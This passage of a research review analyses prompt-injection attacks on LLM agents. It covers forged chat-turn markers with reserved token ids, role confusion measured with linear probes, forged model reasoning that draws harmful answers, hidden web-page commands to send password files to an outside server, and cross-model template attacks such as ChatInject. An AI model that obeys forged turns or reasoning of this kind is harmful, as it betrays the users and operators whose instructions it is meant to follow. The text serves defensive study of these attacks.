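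Even the 8.1-point gap depends somewhat on the sample and the wording of the forgery. Two further samples of 400 cases gave gaps of 4.9 and 6.9 points, neither of which was significant in every run. Running all 510 direct-harm cases gave a gap of 7.1 points, which was significant. Two other wordings of the forgery gave gaps of –0.3 and 18.8 points. The larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18.0 points on direct harm but no established gap on data stealing.

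#### A marker that backfires

On Llama, an attacker whose markers are split into subwords does worse than one who writes the plain label "System:". The identity gap there combines a gain from reserved ids with a penalty for split markers. With plain labels as the baseline, the gain on direct harm is 97.8 – 51.6 = 46.2 points and the penalty is 51.6 – 39.7 = 11.9 points. For Seed-OSS on data stealing, the gain is 20.8 points and the penalty is 18.5 points, almost half of the identity gap.

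This breakdown is rough because plain labels differ from split markers in more than one way. It suggests that the full gap overstates how much a reserved id helps an attacker who could have used plain labels instead. The full gap is still the right figure for an operator deciding how to encode a marker that the attacker has already typed.

### Replacing the vector at the marker

To test whether the effect comes from the marker's embedding, Zhan and colleagues kept the Reserved token sequence and replaced the input vectors at the marker positions. The prompt's length and all its other vectors stayed the same. The table gives attack success rates, as percentages, on all 510 direct-harm cases.

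| Input at the marker positions | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| the marker's own reserved vector | 84.1 | 98.2 |
| the vector of a different reserved token | 86.9 | 96.1 |
| the vector of the nearest ordinary token | 78.2 | 98.4 |
| the average of the marker's subword vectors | 76.9 | 58.4 |
| for comparison, the marker as subwords | 78.2 | 39.8 |

On Llama, replacing the reserved tokens' vectors with averages of the subword vectors cut the success rate by about 40 points. The number of tokens stayed the same, so it can't explain the drop. The averages still recovered about a third of the difference in success rate between subwords and reserved ids.

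The "nearest" ordinary token is the one whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as the reserved token's. On Llama, its vector worked as well as the original, so reserved tokens aren't the only ones that work. An attacker can't replace vectors inside a model, but can search for substitute markers that survive the subword defence. When Zhan and colleagues tested such a search, ordinary tokens of this kind recovered most of the success lost to that defence on three of four models.

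The results for Qwen3-8B are much weaker evidence. Reserved ids and subwords differed by only about 6 points in this experiment, which left little for any replacement to recover. The nearest ordinary token is also not very near the reserved vector, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.07 out of a possible 1.

The experiment did not test the vector of an unrelated ordinary word, so we can't tell whether Llama needs a vector that resembles a control token, or whether almost any single token's vector would work and only averages and strings of fragments disrupt the model.

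A second test partly addresses this by comparing different ways to split the same marker. Qwen3's tokenizer vocabulary allows 90 ways to build the turn-start marker from ordinary tokens. The researchers picked the version whose average embedding was closest to the reserved vector and the one whose average was farthest. The closest version beat the farthest by at most 16.8 points on the Qwen models and did no better on Llama. Restoring the reserved id gained another 18.3 to 46.8 points on these models. So moving the average of several subwords closer to the reserved vector does not have the same effect as using a single suitable vector.

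### Before and after instruction tuning

If ordinary chat training gives the markers their power, they should have little effect on a base model. Zhan and colleagues tested this on three base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

They couldn't compare attack success rates directly, because base models don't stop at the end of a turn and their output is hard to score as a tool call. Instead, they added the beginning of a tool call to each prompt and looked at which tool the model was about to name. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The researchers took the difference between the logits for the attacker's tool and the user's tool:

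$$m=z_{\text{attacker}}-z_{\text{user}}$$

They then computed the identity gap as $m$ in Matched minus $m$ in Split. Increasing $m$ by 1 multiplies the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's by about 2.7. The table shows the gap for 200 cases.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | –0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | –2.60 | +0.33 |

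All three instruction-tuned models favoured the attacker's tool more when the markers had reserved ids. None of their base versions did, and two favoured it less. Tuning barely changed the effect of the extra tokens, so it didn't simply make the models more sensitive to odd tokenization. This is fairly direct evidence that the developers' normal training gives reserved markers extra influence without a planted trigger.

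The sizes of these gaps are harder to interpret. Seed-OSS has a gap of only 0.33 logits here but 58.6 points in attack success on direct harm, possibly because the researchers made every model begin its tool call in Qwen's format, which Seed-OSS doesn't use. The measure also skips any reasoning the model would do before calling a tool.

The comparison doesn't include Llama or GLM. It also covers all the training between the two versions of each model, so it can't show whether the effect comes from example dialogues, reinforcement learning or training on tool use.

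### Reasoning can rescue a split marker

Qwen3-8B normally reasons in writing before it acts, and its chat template has a setting that turns this off. With reasoning off, the identity gap on direct harm widened from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Attacks with reserved ids succeeded slightly more often, while the success rate of attacks with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. A gap of about 26 points also appeared on data stealing, where there had been none.

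Turning off reasoning might make a model worse at using tools in general, but that wouldn't explain why the attacks with reserved ids still worked. The split attacks failed mainly because the model called no tool. On direct harm, the share of outputs without a tool call rose from 25% to 64%.

Without the reserved vector, the model's reasoning clearly helped the injection take effect, but it wasn't always necessary. More than a third of the split attacks worked on Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, so Zhan and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the injection needs reasoning. With reasoning on, the model apparently inferred from the text that a new turn had begun and then followed the instruction in it.

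*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning helped attackers. It tested four kinds of injection in four AgentDojo settings on Qwen-Flash, a hosted model. Attacks succeeded more often with reasoning on in 14 of the 16 combinations.

The effect was smaller on Qwen3-32B, where turning off reasoning widened the direct-harm gap from 17.6 to 34.7 points. On GLM-4.5 the gap changed by only 2 to 4 points, because the success rate with split markers was already low and had little room to fall.

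### Why an earlier study found no effect

Deng and colleagues had already compared reserved and split markers on Qwen3-8B and reached the opposite conclusion, that the attack depends on text laid out like tags rather than on particular special tokens. They measured the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call. Splitting each role marker into single characters lowered it only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Replacing the markers' angle brackets with HTML codes lowered it to 46.29%, and removing the brackets lowered it to 0.05%.

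When Zhan and colleagues split markers into single characters, the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B fell by about 54 percentage points. They argue that Deng and colleagues missed this effect because the measure Deng's team used was already close to 100%.

A simplified example with two possible tools shows how that can happen. If $m$ is again the difference between the logits, the probability of the attacker's tool is

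$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Suppose that splitting the markers reduces $m$ from 11 to 7. The odds in favour of the attacker's tool fall by a factor of about 55, but its probability falls only from 99.998% to 99.909%. If $m$ had started at 2, the same reduction would have lowered the probability from 88% to 12%.

To check this explanation, Zhan and colleagues applied a version of the earlier measure to their own data. They forced each model to begin a tool call and computed the probability that it would name the attacker's tool. Splitting the markers lowered the average from 99.998% to 99.860% on Qwen3-8B and from 95.52% to 55.72% on Llama-3.1-8B. Before the split, every Qwen case was above 99%, compared with about half of the Llama cases. The Qwen result nearly reproduces the earlier one, and the Llama result shows that the measure can detect an effect on another model.

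But the ceiling can't be the whole explanation. If Qwen3-8B still chose the attacker's tool 99.86% of the time, its attack success rate shouldn't have dropped by 54 points. Most failures must happen before the model names a tool, either while it reasons or when it decides whether to call one. Forcing it to begin a tool call skips both steps. This is an inference, but it fits the test without reasoning, in which most outputs for the split attacks contained no tool call.

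The two measures also may not match. Deng and colleagues describe theirs as the probability of generating the token for the target tool call, which may include the decision to make a call. If so, the check by Zhan and colleagues measures something slightly different.

#### Selection and wording

Deng and colleagues included only cases in which their attack had worked and a plainly worded injection had failed. This selection pushes the starting probability towards 100%, but it doesn't by itself remove the effect. When Zhan and colleagues selected cases on the same principle, their gap on Qwen3-8B rose from 8.1 to 12.8 points for direct harm.

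The wording of the forgery may matter more. Deng and colleagues forged an assistant reply followed by a new user message, not a system turn. When Zhan and colleagues tried a forgery with the same order of turns on Qwen3-8B, it succeeded 94.4% of the time in Matched and 94.7% in Split. The earlier study may therefore have been partly right about Qwen3-8B for this kind of forgery, at least when the tokenizer splits the markers into its usual subwords. On Llama, the same forgery had a gap of 54.6 points between the two conditions, so the conclusion doesn't extend to models in general.

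### What the vector might mean to the model

Zhan and colleagues attribute their results to chat training, in which reserved markers appear only at genuine turn boundaries. The markers' vectors therefore come to signal that a new turn with instructions has begun, and a forged marker triggers the same response because it has the same vector. When the marker is split into ordinary subwords, the model has to infer the new turn from the text.

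The comparison of base and tuned models supports the idea that training creates the signal, as does a test in which the researchers changed the forged speaker from the system to the user. The gap stayed within 3 points on Qwen3-8B and Llama, which suggests that the boundary mattered there rather than the authority of the named speaker. But on GLM-4.5, the direct-harm gap fell from 59.0 to 34.1 points because a split user marker worked much better than a split system marker.

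The vector replacements fit the explanation less well, because neither of the other reserved tokens that worked normally opens a turn. The one that worked on Qwen3-8B marks the end of a text or fills unused space, and the one that worked on Llama marks calls to built-in tools. The forged role names were still there in ordinary text, so perhaps the models treat any control token as a boundary when a role name follows it. But Llama also responded to an ordinary token's vector, so it may be reacting to something broader than a learned turn signal.

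The experiments show that the vector at the marker can change whether an agent obeys, particularly on Llama. They don't show which speaker the model attributes the text to, because they measure only its tool calls and the logits for tool names. The models could recognise a new turn, or the control token could just make the instruction easier to follow by separating it from the tool result.

### Results on longer tasks and other models

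Most of these figures come from a single tool call. On AgentDojo, which runs whole tasks, the identity gap over 409 pairs of user tasks and attacks was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points for Qwen3-32B.

Attacks succeed less often on AgentDojo to begin with, so a smaller gap there doesn't necessarily mean that the ids matter less. On a set of banking tasks, the attack success rate against Llama fell from 19.1% in Matched to 6.7% in Split. The gap is only 12.4 points, but about two thirds of the successful attacks disappeared. The proportion was slightly lower on InjecAgent's direct-harm cases. For Qwen3-8B, the gap on one set of travel tasks was 25.5 points, far larger than its gap on InjecAgent.

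#### When the attack hardly needs the id

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, made a similar comparison on five open-weight models and found a much smaller average effect. They hid an instruction in the text for a harmless task, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence, and checked whether the model's output contained the string the attacker wanted. A forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with reserved ids and 92.8% without them, compared with 62.4% for the same instruction with no markers. They therefore attribute 30.4 percentage points to the marker's appearance and only 7.1 to its id.

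This comparison also has a ceiling effect. The forgery succeeded 92.8% of the time without reserved ids, so the ids could add at most 7.2 points, and they added nearly all of that. An attacker didn't need the ids for this task, but they might add more to a harder attack, which this result can't measure.

When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to the system message telling the model to treat the user's message as data, the ids mattered far more on two of the models. The table gives attack success rates in per cent with that sentence included.

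| Model | No markers | Forged turn without reserved ids | Forged turn with reserved ids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 23.3 | 99.0 |

The extra sentence's effect varied widely between models, stopping nearly every attack on Gemma-4-31B and none on gpt-oss-20b. Without that sentence, forged system turns succeeded less often on average with reserved ids (46.9%) than without them (68.0%). An identity gap measured on one task and one kind of forgery is therefore a poor guide to the gap on others.

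#### Hosted models

Zhan and colleagues could choose the token ids only because they ran open-weight models themselves. On a hosted service, outside researchers can test whether a forged turn works, but they can't measure how much of its success comes from the ids.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested forged user turns on six hosted models, using office tasks from AgentDojo. It compared how often a model followed a malicious instruction in a tool result with how often it followed the same instruction from the real user. The table gives these rates as percentages.

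| Model | From the real user | From a forged user turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 |

On four of the six models, the forged turn was nearly as effective as a real request or slightly more effective. Edelman and colleagues think the typed markers reach these models as ordinary text, and they contrast the result with the weaker split attacks in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. The two findings are compatible because a reserved id can make one forgery much more effective while another works well without it, as happened on Qwen3-8B.

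The attacker in this test had some advantages. Edelman and colleagues allowed any text in the tool result and did not escape any characters, though some real tools would. Their forgeries also imitated the way users write, so the figures don't isolate the markers' contribution.

All of these experiments test prompt injection, so they don't measure how much reserved ids help a user get an answer to a harmful question. A jailbreak also has to overcome refusal, so its identity gap could be quite different from the 39 to 66 points measured on agents.

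## How models judge who is speaking

Forged turns sometimes work even when their markers reach the model as subwords, and on Qwen3-8B they work nearly as well as with reserved ids. So text alone can lead a model to treat one speaker's words as another's. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that this mistake, which they call role confusion, is the root cause of prompt injection. On their account, a model infers who wrote a passage mostly from its style, whatever tags surround it, and gives the passage that speaker's authority. (A tag means all the tokens a chat template uses to open or close a role.) If they are right, an attacker can imitate a user, or even the model's own reasoning, without typing any format tokens.

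### Role probes

To test this, Ye and colleagues needed to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. The usual tool is a linear probe, but ordinary conversations make poor training data for one. User messages come in user tags and are often questions, while reasoning comes in reasoning tags and tends to read like hurried notes. A probe trained on these conversations could learn to detect the tags, the style or both.

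The researchers therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped each passage in the tags of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The five copies contain the same words, so a probe can tell them apart only by how the tags change the model's internal vectors. Some templates put reasoning before the reply, which would make the assistant copy start later, so the researchers added filler text to even out the starting positions.

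For a token with internal vector $h$, the probe computes the probability of each role $r$ as

$$P(r\mid h)=\frac{e^{w_r\cdot h+b_r}}{\sum_{r'}e^{w_{r'}\cdot h+b_{r'}}}$$

where the probe learns $w_r$ and $b_r$ in training. Call the probability it gives to "user" the token's user reading, and likewise for the other roles. The readings below come from a middle layer and cover only the text between the tags, not the tags themselves. Ye and colleagues kept a probe only if it also identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, a kind of text it had never seen in training.

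### When tags and style disagree

They first tried the probes on gpt-oss-20b with a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning reading of 85%. When they deleted all the tags, it was 83%. When they instead put the whole conversation inside user tags, as if a user had pasted it in, the reasoning reading was 85% again, and the user reading of the same text was only 2%.

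A probe trained only on tags learns the direction in which a reasoning tag shifts the model's vectors. It can also respond to style, because text that sounds like reasoning apparently shifts the vectors in much the same direction.

Ye and colleagues ran a larger test with 200 conversations and four open-weight models. Real people wrote the user messages, and each model wrote its own replies. The researchers put the conversations inside tool tags, which roughly matches an attack in which an agent reads the attacker's message on a web page. The table gives average readings in per cent.

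| Model | User text in user tags: user reading | User text in tool tags: user reading | User text in tool tags: tool reading | Assistant text in tool tags: assistant reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 | 85.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 | 93.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 | 90.4 |

User text inside tool tags had a user reading that stayed between 76% and 88%, and its tool reading never reached 20%. If tags determined the readings, the user reading would have been near zero.

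The tags did have some effect, and the probe's formula allows a rough estimate of its size. The logarithm of the ratio between two readings is a linear function of $h$, so contributions from the text and the tag simply add up. Let $S$ be the text's push towards "user" over "tool". Suppose that a user tag adds $T$ to this and a tool tag subtracts the same amount:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{user}\mid h)}{P(\text{tool}\mid h)}=S\pm T$$

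For Qwen3-30B-A3B, $S+T=\ln(83.6/4.1)\approx 3.0$ and $S-T=\ln(75.7/19.5)\approx 1.4$, so $S$ is about 2.2 and $T$ about 0.8. The text therefore counts for between two and three times as much as the tag. The same calculation gives a factor of about three for Nemotron and five for gpt-oss-120b. These are estimates from averages, but they suggest that Ye and colleagues overstate their case when they write that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", because the tag still has some effect in all three models.

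"Style" also has a broad meaning in this test. The user messages differ from other text in what they ask for as well as in their phrasing, so the readings could depend on content. Separating the two requires changing the phrasing while keeping the content the same.

For the system role, position seems to matter most. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, with its proper tags, 100 tokens in. The probes gave the system prompt a system reading of about 5%, while untagged text at the start came close to 100%. The probes can't have learned this from their own training data, where position was unrelated to role, so the model itself must have learned to associate early text with the system role, perhaps as a shortcut from training in which the system prompt always came first.

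### Forged reasoning

Attackers have reason to imitate a model's own reasoning, because the model is supposed to act on the conclusions it reaches there. Ye and colleagues tested whether a model would trust outside text in the same way. They had another model write short passages in the style of the target model's reasoning, each concluding that a particular harmful request was allowed, and sent each passage with its request as an ordinary user message.

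The researchers tested this attack on six OpenAI models from 2025, using the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. The models gave harmful answers to between 0% and 4% of the plain requests and, on average, about 60% of those with forged reasoning. The rate with forged reasoning was over 80% for gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% for three sizes of GPT-5. The attack also worked on three models from Chinese companies: GLM-4.6 (92%), Kimi-K2-Instruct (84%) and MiniMax-M2 (74%). The same outside model wrote the forgeries and judged the replies, but the researchers report similar results with a different one. They expect further safety training to teach models to spot this attack, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

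Forged reasoning also made attacks on agents much more successful. The agents had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden fake command to send a file of passwords to an outside server. With the command alone, the attack succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time on every other model. Adding forged reasoning to the page raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

The forgeries seem to have worked mainly because they imitated the style of the model's reasoning, not because they made a good case for answering. Ye and colleagues replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones that depended on irrelevant facts about the user, and the success rate was 60%, compared with 63% for the plausible versions. When the forgeries were instead rewritten in normal language with their original justifications, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

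They also changed one aspect of the style at a time. The table shows the forged text's average reasoning reading and the attack success rate, both as percentages.

| What the rewriting removed | Reasoning reading | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 79 | 61 |
| characteristic pronouns | 75 | 58 |
| the most characteristic phrase | 65 | 42 |
| the five most characteristic phrases | 60 | 42 |
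| characteristic sentence structure | 42 | 26 |
| all of the style | 20 | 10 |

The reading and the success rate fall together, apart from a tie between the two phrase tests. The exact figures are less certain. Ye and colleagues attribute them to gpt-oss-20b, but 61% and 10% are also the averages for all six models, and their main results put gpt-oss-20b above 80%. They also give the reasoning reading after a full rewrite as 29% elsewhere in the paper, not 20%.

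*Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that input can make reasoning models skip their safety reasoning even when it contains no template tokens.

#### What the rewriting controls for

The rewritten forgeries contain the same request and justification inside the same user tags, so the content of the argument can't be the main reason for the drop. The rewriting could still have made the argument less forceful, because the instructions also asked for less repetition and fewer unusual terms. But this probably doesn't matter much, because if an absurd argument works about as well as a plausible one, a slightly weaker argument should work too.

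Another explanation is harder to exclude. A passage that looks like the model's reasoning and ends with a decision to comply may make compliance more likely in much the same way as a prefill, whether or not the model has mistaken who wrote it. Style would matter here too, because the passage has to resemble text that the model has learned to continue. Telling the explanations apart requires examining the role readings.

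### Role readings and attack success

On gpt-oss-20b, the probe's average reading for reasoning was 79% on the forged passages and 68% on the model's genuine reasoning in the same conversations. After the rewriting, the reading was 29% for reasoning and 63% for user, so the probe mostly identified the text correctly as the user's.

Ye and colleagues then ranked all 626 attempts, original and rewritten, by their reasoning reading and divided them into groups. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest readings and 90% in the group with the highest. This result adds less evidence than the range suggests, because the original forgeries had high readings and succeeded often, while the rewritten ones had low readings and mostly failed. Mixing the two sets would produce a steep curve even if the reading did not predict success within either set.

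Their experiment on agents handles this problem better. They wrote 212 templates around one command to steal a file. Some templates stated in plain words that the command came from the user or from a tool, others used headers from other models' chat formats, and some gave no indication of a role. They placed the resulting texts in web pages and ran 1,000 trials with gpt-oss-20b. The command's words never changed, so any difference in its user reading came from the text around it.

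Only 24% of the templates declared a user, but every template in the top 5% by user reading did. The highest reading came from a ChatML user header, although gpt-oss-20b uses a different format. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user readings and 70% in the group with the highest.

A template that claims to quote the user might simply be more persuasive, so the researchers fitted a regression that accounts for the declared role. If $p$ is the probability of success and $U$ the user reading on a scale from 0 to 1, their result is

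$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-2.16+6.01\,U+0.84\,D_{\text{user}}-0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

where $D_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the template declares a user and 0 otherwise, and $D_{\text{tool}}$ does the same for a tool. Raising the user reading by 10 percentage points multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. Declaring a user multiplies them by a further 2.3 at the same reading. The reading therefore carries information that the template's stated role doesn't, although some other feature of the wording could still affect both the reading and the outcome.

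#### Results on other models

Ye and colleagues probed four models from three developers, with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, which is enough to show that the effect of style on role readings isn't peculiar to one model. There is much less evidence linking those readings to behaviour, because both success curves come from gpt-oss-20b alone. There are no readings for o4-mini and GPT-5, because outsiders can't see those models' internal vectors.

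In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested an adapted version of the probes on two newer open-weight models. They work for Operant AI, a security vendor, and describe the study as an early indicator. For each model, they used 2,000 prompt injections and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format. They scored how much the untrusted text resembled system text inside the model, and compared this score with Attention Tracker, an existing measure that detects when the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction.

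The table gives AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Attacks | Role probe | Attention Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | successful | 0.822 | 0.949 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | failed | 0.631 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | successful | 0.802 | 0.887 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | failed | 0.757 | 0.636 |

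On both models, the role probe was better at telling successful attacks from harmless text than at telling failed attacks from harmless text, though the difference was small on Gemma. This is expected if role confusion helps attacks succeed. Attention Tracker did better than the probe on successful attacks, so the probe isn't the best available sign that an attack will work.

The choice of attacks may also have improved the role probe's results. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that added a sentence presenting the instruction as authoritative. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, and the added sentence alone could raise the system reading. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that the scores may reflect differences in wording, length or source, and they cite a case study in which such surface features could account for a probe's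 near-perfect score.

### Changing the reading directly

Changing the style of forged text changes both the role the model assigns to it and how often the attack succeeds. This could be because the assigned role affects whether the attack succeeds, or because style affects the two separately. The direct test is to change the model's internal vectors without changing the text and see whether the attack still works.

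In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) describes a defence he developed at Microsoft. It finds a direction in a model's internal vectors that makes the model follow injected instructions, then subtracts that direction at every token of a tool result. He also trained role probes and tested whether shifting the vectors along the line between "user" and "tool" affected attacks. The shift affected attacks on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-30B, one of the models Ye and colleagues had probed.

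The readings showed the same split. On gpt-oss-20b, successful injections had higher user readings than blocked ones at all 12 layers Russinovich examined. On Qwen3-30B, the readings did not predict success. That model still had a direction that controlled whether it followed injections, and adding that direction raised attack success by 14 percentage points. Russinovich found this direction without using roles, by comparing injections the model had followed with ones it had resisted.

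Even on gpt-oss-20b, one part of the original account did not hold up. Injected text did not have to look more like a user's message than the text around it for an attack to succeed. In 96% of his samples, the probe scored the injected text higher as tool output than the legitimate record next to it. Attacks were still more likely to succeed when the injected text had a higher user score. His attacks were mostly instructions hidden in emails and web pages, and these may have resembled a user's writing less than the templates that Ye and colleagues tested.

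#### What a linear probe can miss

A model may hold information that a probe can read but that doesn't affect the model's next action. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, looked for this in Qwen-2.5-7B. They define "role" as whether a piece of text is an instruction to carry out or data to process, regardless of its tags. In their prompts, the same command follows either a request to execute it or a request to summarise it, with or without quotation marks. To check that their probe wasn't just detecting quotation marks, they reversed the link between quotation and role between training and testing. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.924, and a similar probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.918.

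They then took pairs of prompts that called for different tools and copied part of one prompt's vector into the other. If $d$ is a vector of length 1 that points from "data" to "instruction", $h$ the original vector and $h^D$ the one from the other prompt, the new vector is

$$h'=h+d\,(d\cdot(h^D-h))$$

This intervention replaces only the component along $d$. In layers 8 to 16, it never changed which tool the model chose, although a probe could already read the role there. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of pairs, while replacing everything except that component changed it in only 4% to 7%. So even if a probe can clearly read the role in a middle layer, where Ye and colleagues usually took their readings, that doesn't show that the model uses the role information at that layer.

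In the later result, both prompts in each pair were genuine instructions, one about the weather and one about arithmetic, so there was no difference in role to copy. If copying the "role" component still changed which tool the model chose, the component must also have contained information about which tool to use. A direction found by comparing two roles can therefore represent other things as well. Yu and colleagues say that this test measures sensitivity along the direction and doesn't isolate role.

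Yu and colleagues also moved the vectors away from "instruction" in layer 24 during attacks. This lowered the attacks' success rate on Qwen-2.5-7B from 46% to 26% without affecting accuracy on harmless tasks, which is some evidence that the direction matters to prompt injection. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, any effect was within sampling error.

The information needed to predict whether an attack will succeed may also appear only after the model starts to write. Russinovich studied attacks that change one argument of a legitimate tool call. His probes on the injected text predicted success barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.527, while probes on the tokens where the model wrote the altered argument reached between 0.824 and 0.903. In these attacks, the model quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and later adopted it. Ye and colleagues stress that role readings predict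 success before the model generates any tokens, but that may not be true of this kind of attack.

On this evidence, role confusion is a well-supported explanation for gpt-oss-20b, where changing style changes the readings, the readings predict success, and altering the role signal affects injections. On Qwen3-30B, style strongly affects the readings, but they don't seem to control what the model does.

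### Style and reserved tokens together

In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, the text of the forged turns stayed the same, yet reserved ids mattered a lot. This is puzzling if style decides who a model takes the speaker to be, but the two research groups measured different things.

| | Ye and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they changed | the style of the text, or the role it claimed | the ids of forged markers |
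| What they kept the same | the justification or the command | all of the text |
| Where they looked inside the model | the text between the tags | the markers |
| What counted as success | a harmful answer, or an attempt to steal a file | a call to the attacker's tool |
| Models they examined internally or by token id | gpt-oss-20b and 120b, Nemotron-3-Nano, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B and 32B, Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5, Seed-OSS-36B |

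Zhan and colleagues used one fixed wording for the forged turns on each model, so their identity gap measures what a reserved id adds to that wording, not how far a more convincing imitation would get without one. Ye and colleagues changed the style inside genuine tags to test how strongly text can compete with the real markers around it, but they didn't test an attacker adding a forged marker with its reserved id.

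The groups also examined different tokens. The role probes read the tokens of a passage but skip the markers. A model can also attend directly to a marker when it chooses its next action, so the vector there might affect the choice even if it hardly changes the readings of the surrounding text. Role probes of this kind could therefore miss an effect like the one on Llama, where changing only the vectors at the markers could make attacks much weaker.

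The role an attacker imitates also matters. Reasoning has a distinctive style that a forger can copy closely, but users write in many different ways, so Ye and colleagues had to use declared roles for their agent templates. On most of their models, a fake user command hidden in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time without forged reasoning, although some of the failures may have come from training against that familiar attack. A reserved marker adds more when style only weakly indicates the speaker. This would explain why token ids matter so much for forged system and user turns while forged reasoning needs none, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

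The GLM family shows both effects. GLM-4.5 was one of the models on which reserved ids mattered most, and on its successor, GLM-4.6, forged reasoning without format tokens succeeded on 92% of harmful requests. The versions and tasks differ, but these results make it unlikely that some families respond only to markers and others only to style. Results from Llama-3.1-8B support the same conclusion. Attacks on it also depended heavily on reserved ids, yet Yu and colleagues could tell from its vectors whether the wording presented a command as an instruction or as data.

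#### The one family in both studies

Qwen3 is the only family that both groups examined internally or by token id. It also has the smallest identity gap, because the marker's text accounts for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B. A reader who knew only the probe results might therefore underestimate how much reserved ids matter on Llama, GLM or Seed-OSS, which Ye and colleagues did not probe.

Zhan and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both found that text can do much of what a marker does, but their results concern different properties of text. In Zhan and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, the exact spelling of the marker mattered. Attack success fell by 43 points when they replaced the markers with invented ones of the same length, and capitalising one letter in each split marker had nearly as large an effect. Ye and colleagues' results concern how a whole passage reads. A model could be sensitive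 to the spelling of markers but not to how a passage reads, or the reverse.

Qwen3-8B often seems to rely on its reasoning to recognise a forged turn whose markers are split. That inference would happen after the model has read the prompt, so a probe on the injected text wouldn't necessarily detect it. This might be why role readings failed to predict whether attacks would succeed on Qwen3-30B, which also reasons before it acts, though the two results come from different models and attacks.

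Style and token identity aren't fully separate. Ye and colleagues noticed that gpt-oss-20b's reasoning often begins with "The" directly after a marker, with no space between them. The tokenizer gives this "The" a different id from the one that follows a space in mid-sentence. Only the version without the space strongly raised the reasoning reading. This ordinary token had taken on some of the meaning of a marker, presumably because it so often appeared right after one in training.

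An experiment could settle much of this by testing the same forged turn with and without the imitated style, and with and without reserved ids. It would take role readings both at the markers and in the text. It would need to include Llama or GLM, where the ids matter most, and gpt-oss-20b, where the role readings are most informative.

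## How far the attacks carry over from one model to another

Researchers who report that a format attack transfers may mean that the same method works on many models if the attacker uses each model's own markers, that one model's markers work on another model, or that the attack works on a model whose template the attacker doesn't know. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, and nearly all of it comes from prompt injection against agents, not from jailbreaks.

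### The same method with each model's own markers

*ChatInject* attacked six open-weight models: Qwen-3 with 235 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b, Llama-4-Maverick, GLM-4.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 and xAI's Grok-2. The plain version hides an instruction in a tool result, after a sentence that tells the agent to ignore everything before it. The template version uses the same words but puts that sentence in a forged system turn and the instruction in a forged user turn, using the target model's own markers.

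On average, the template raised the attack success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% on 389 AgentDojo cases and from 15.13% to 45.90% on 1,054 InjecAgent cases. It helped the attacker on every model, but by very different amounts. On InjecAgent, the rate rose from 0.0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5 but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2. *ChatInject* suggests that Grok-2's template gives forged turns little authority because it uses a single separator and plain labels such as "System:". But on AgentDojo, Grok-2's rate rose by 13.2 percentage points, not much less than Llama-4's.

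A second version replaces the bare instruction with a fake seven-turn conversation in which a user gradually explains why the attacker's request is necessary. These conversations succeeded on an average of 7.7% of InjecAgent cases when written in plain text and 52.3% when written with each model's own markers.

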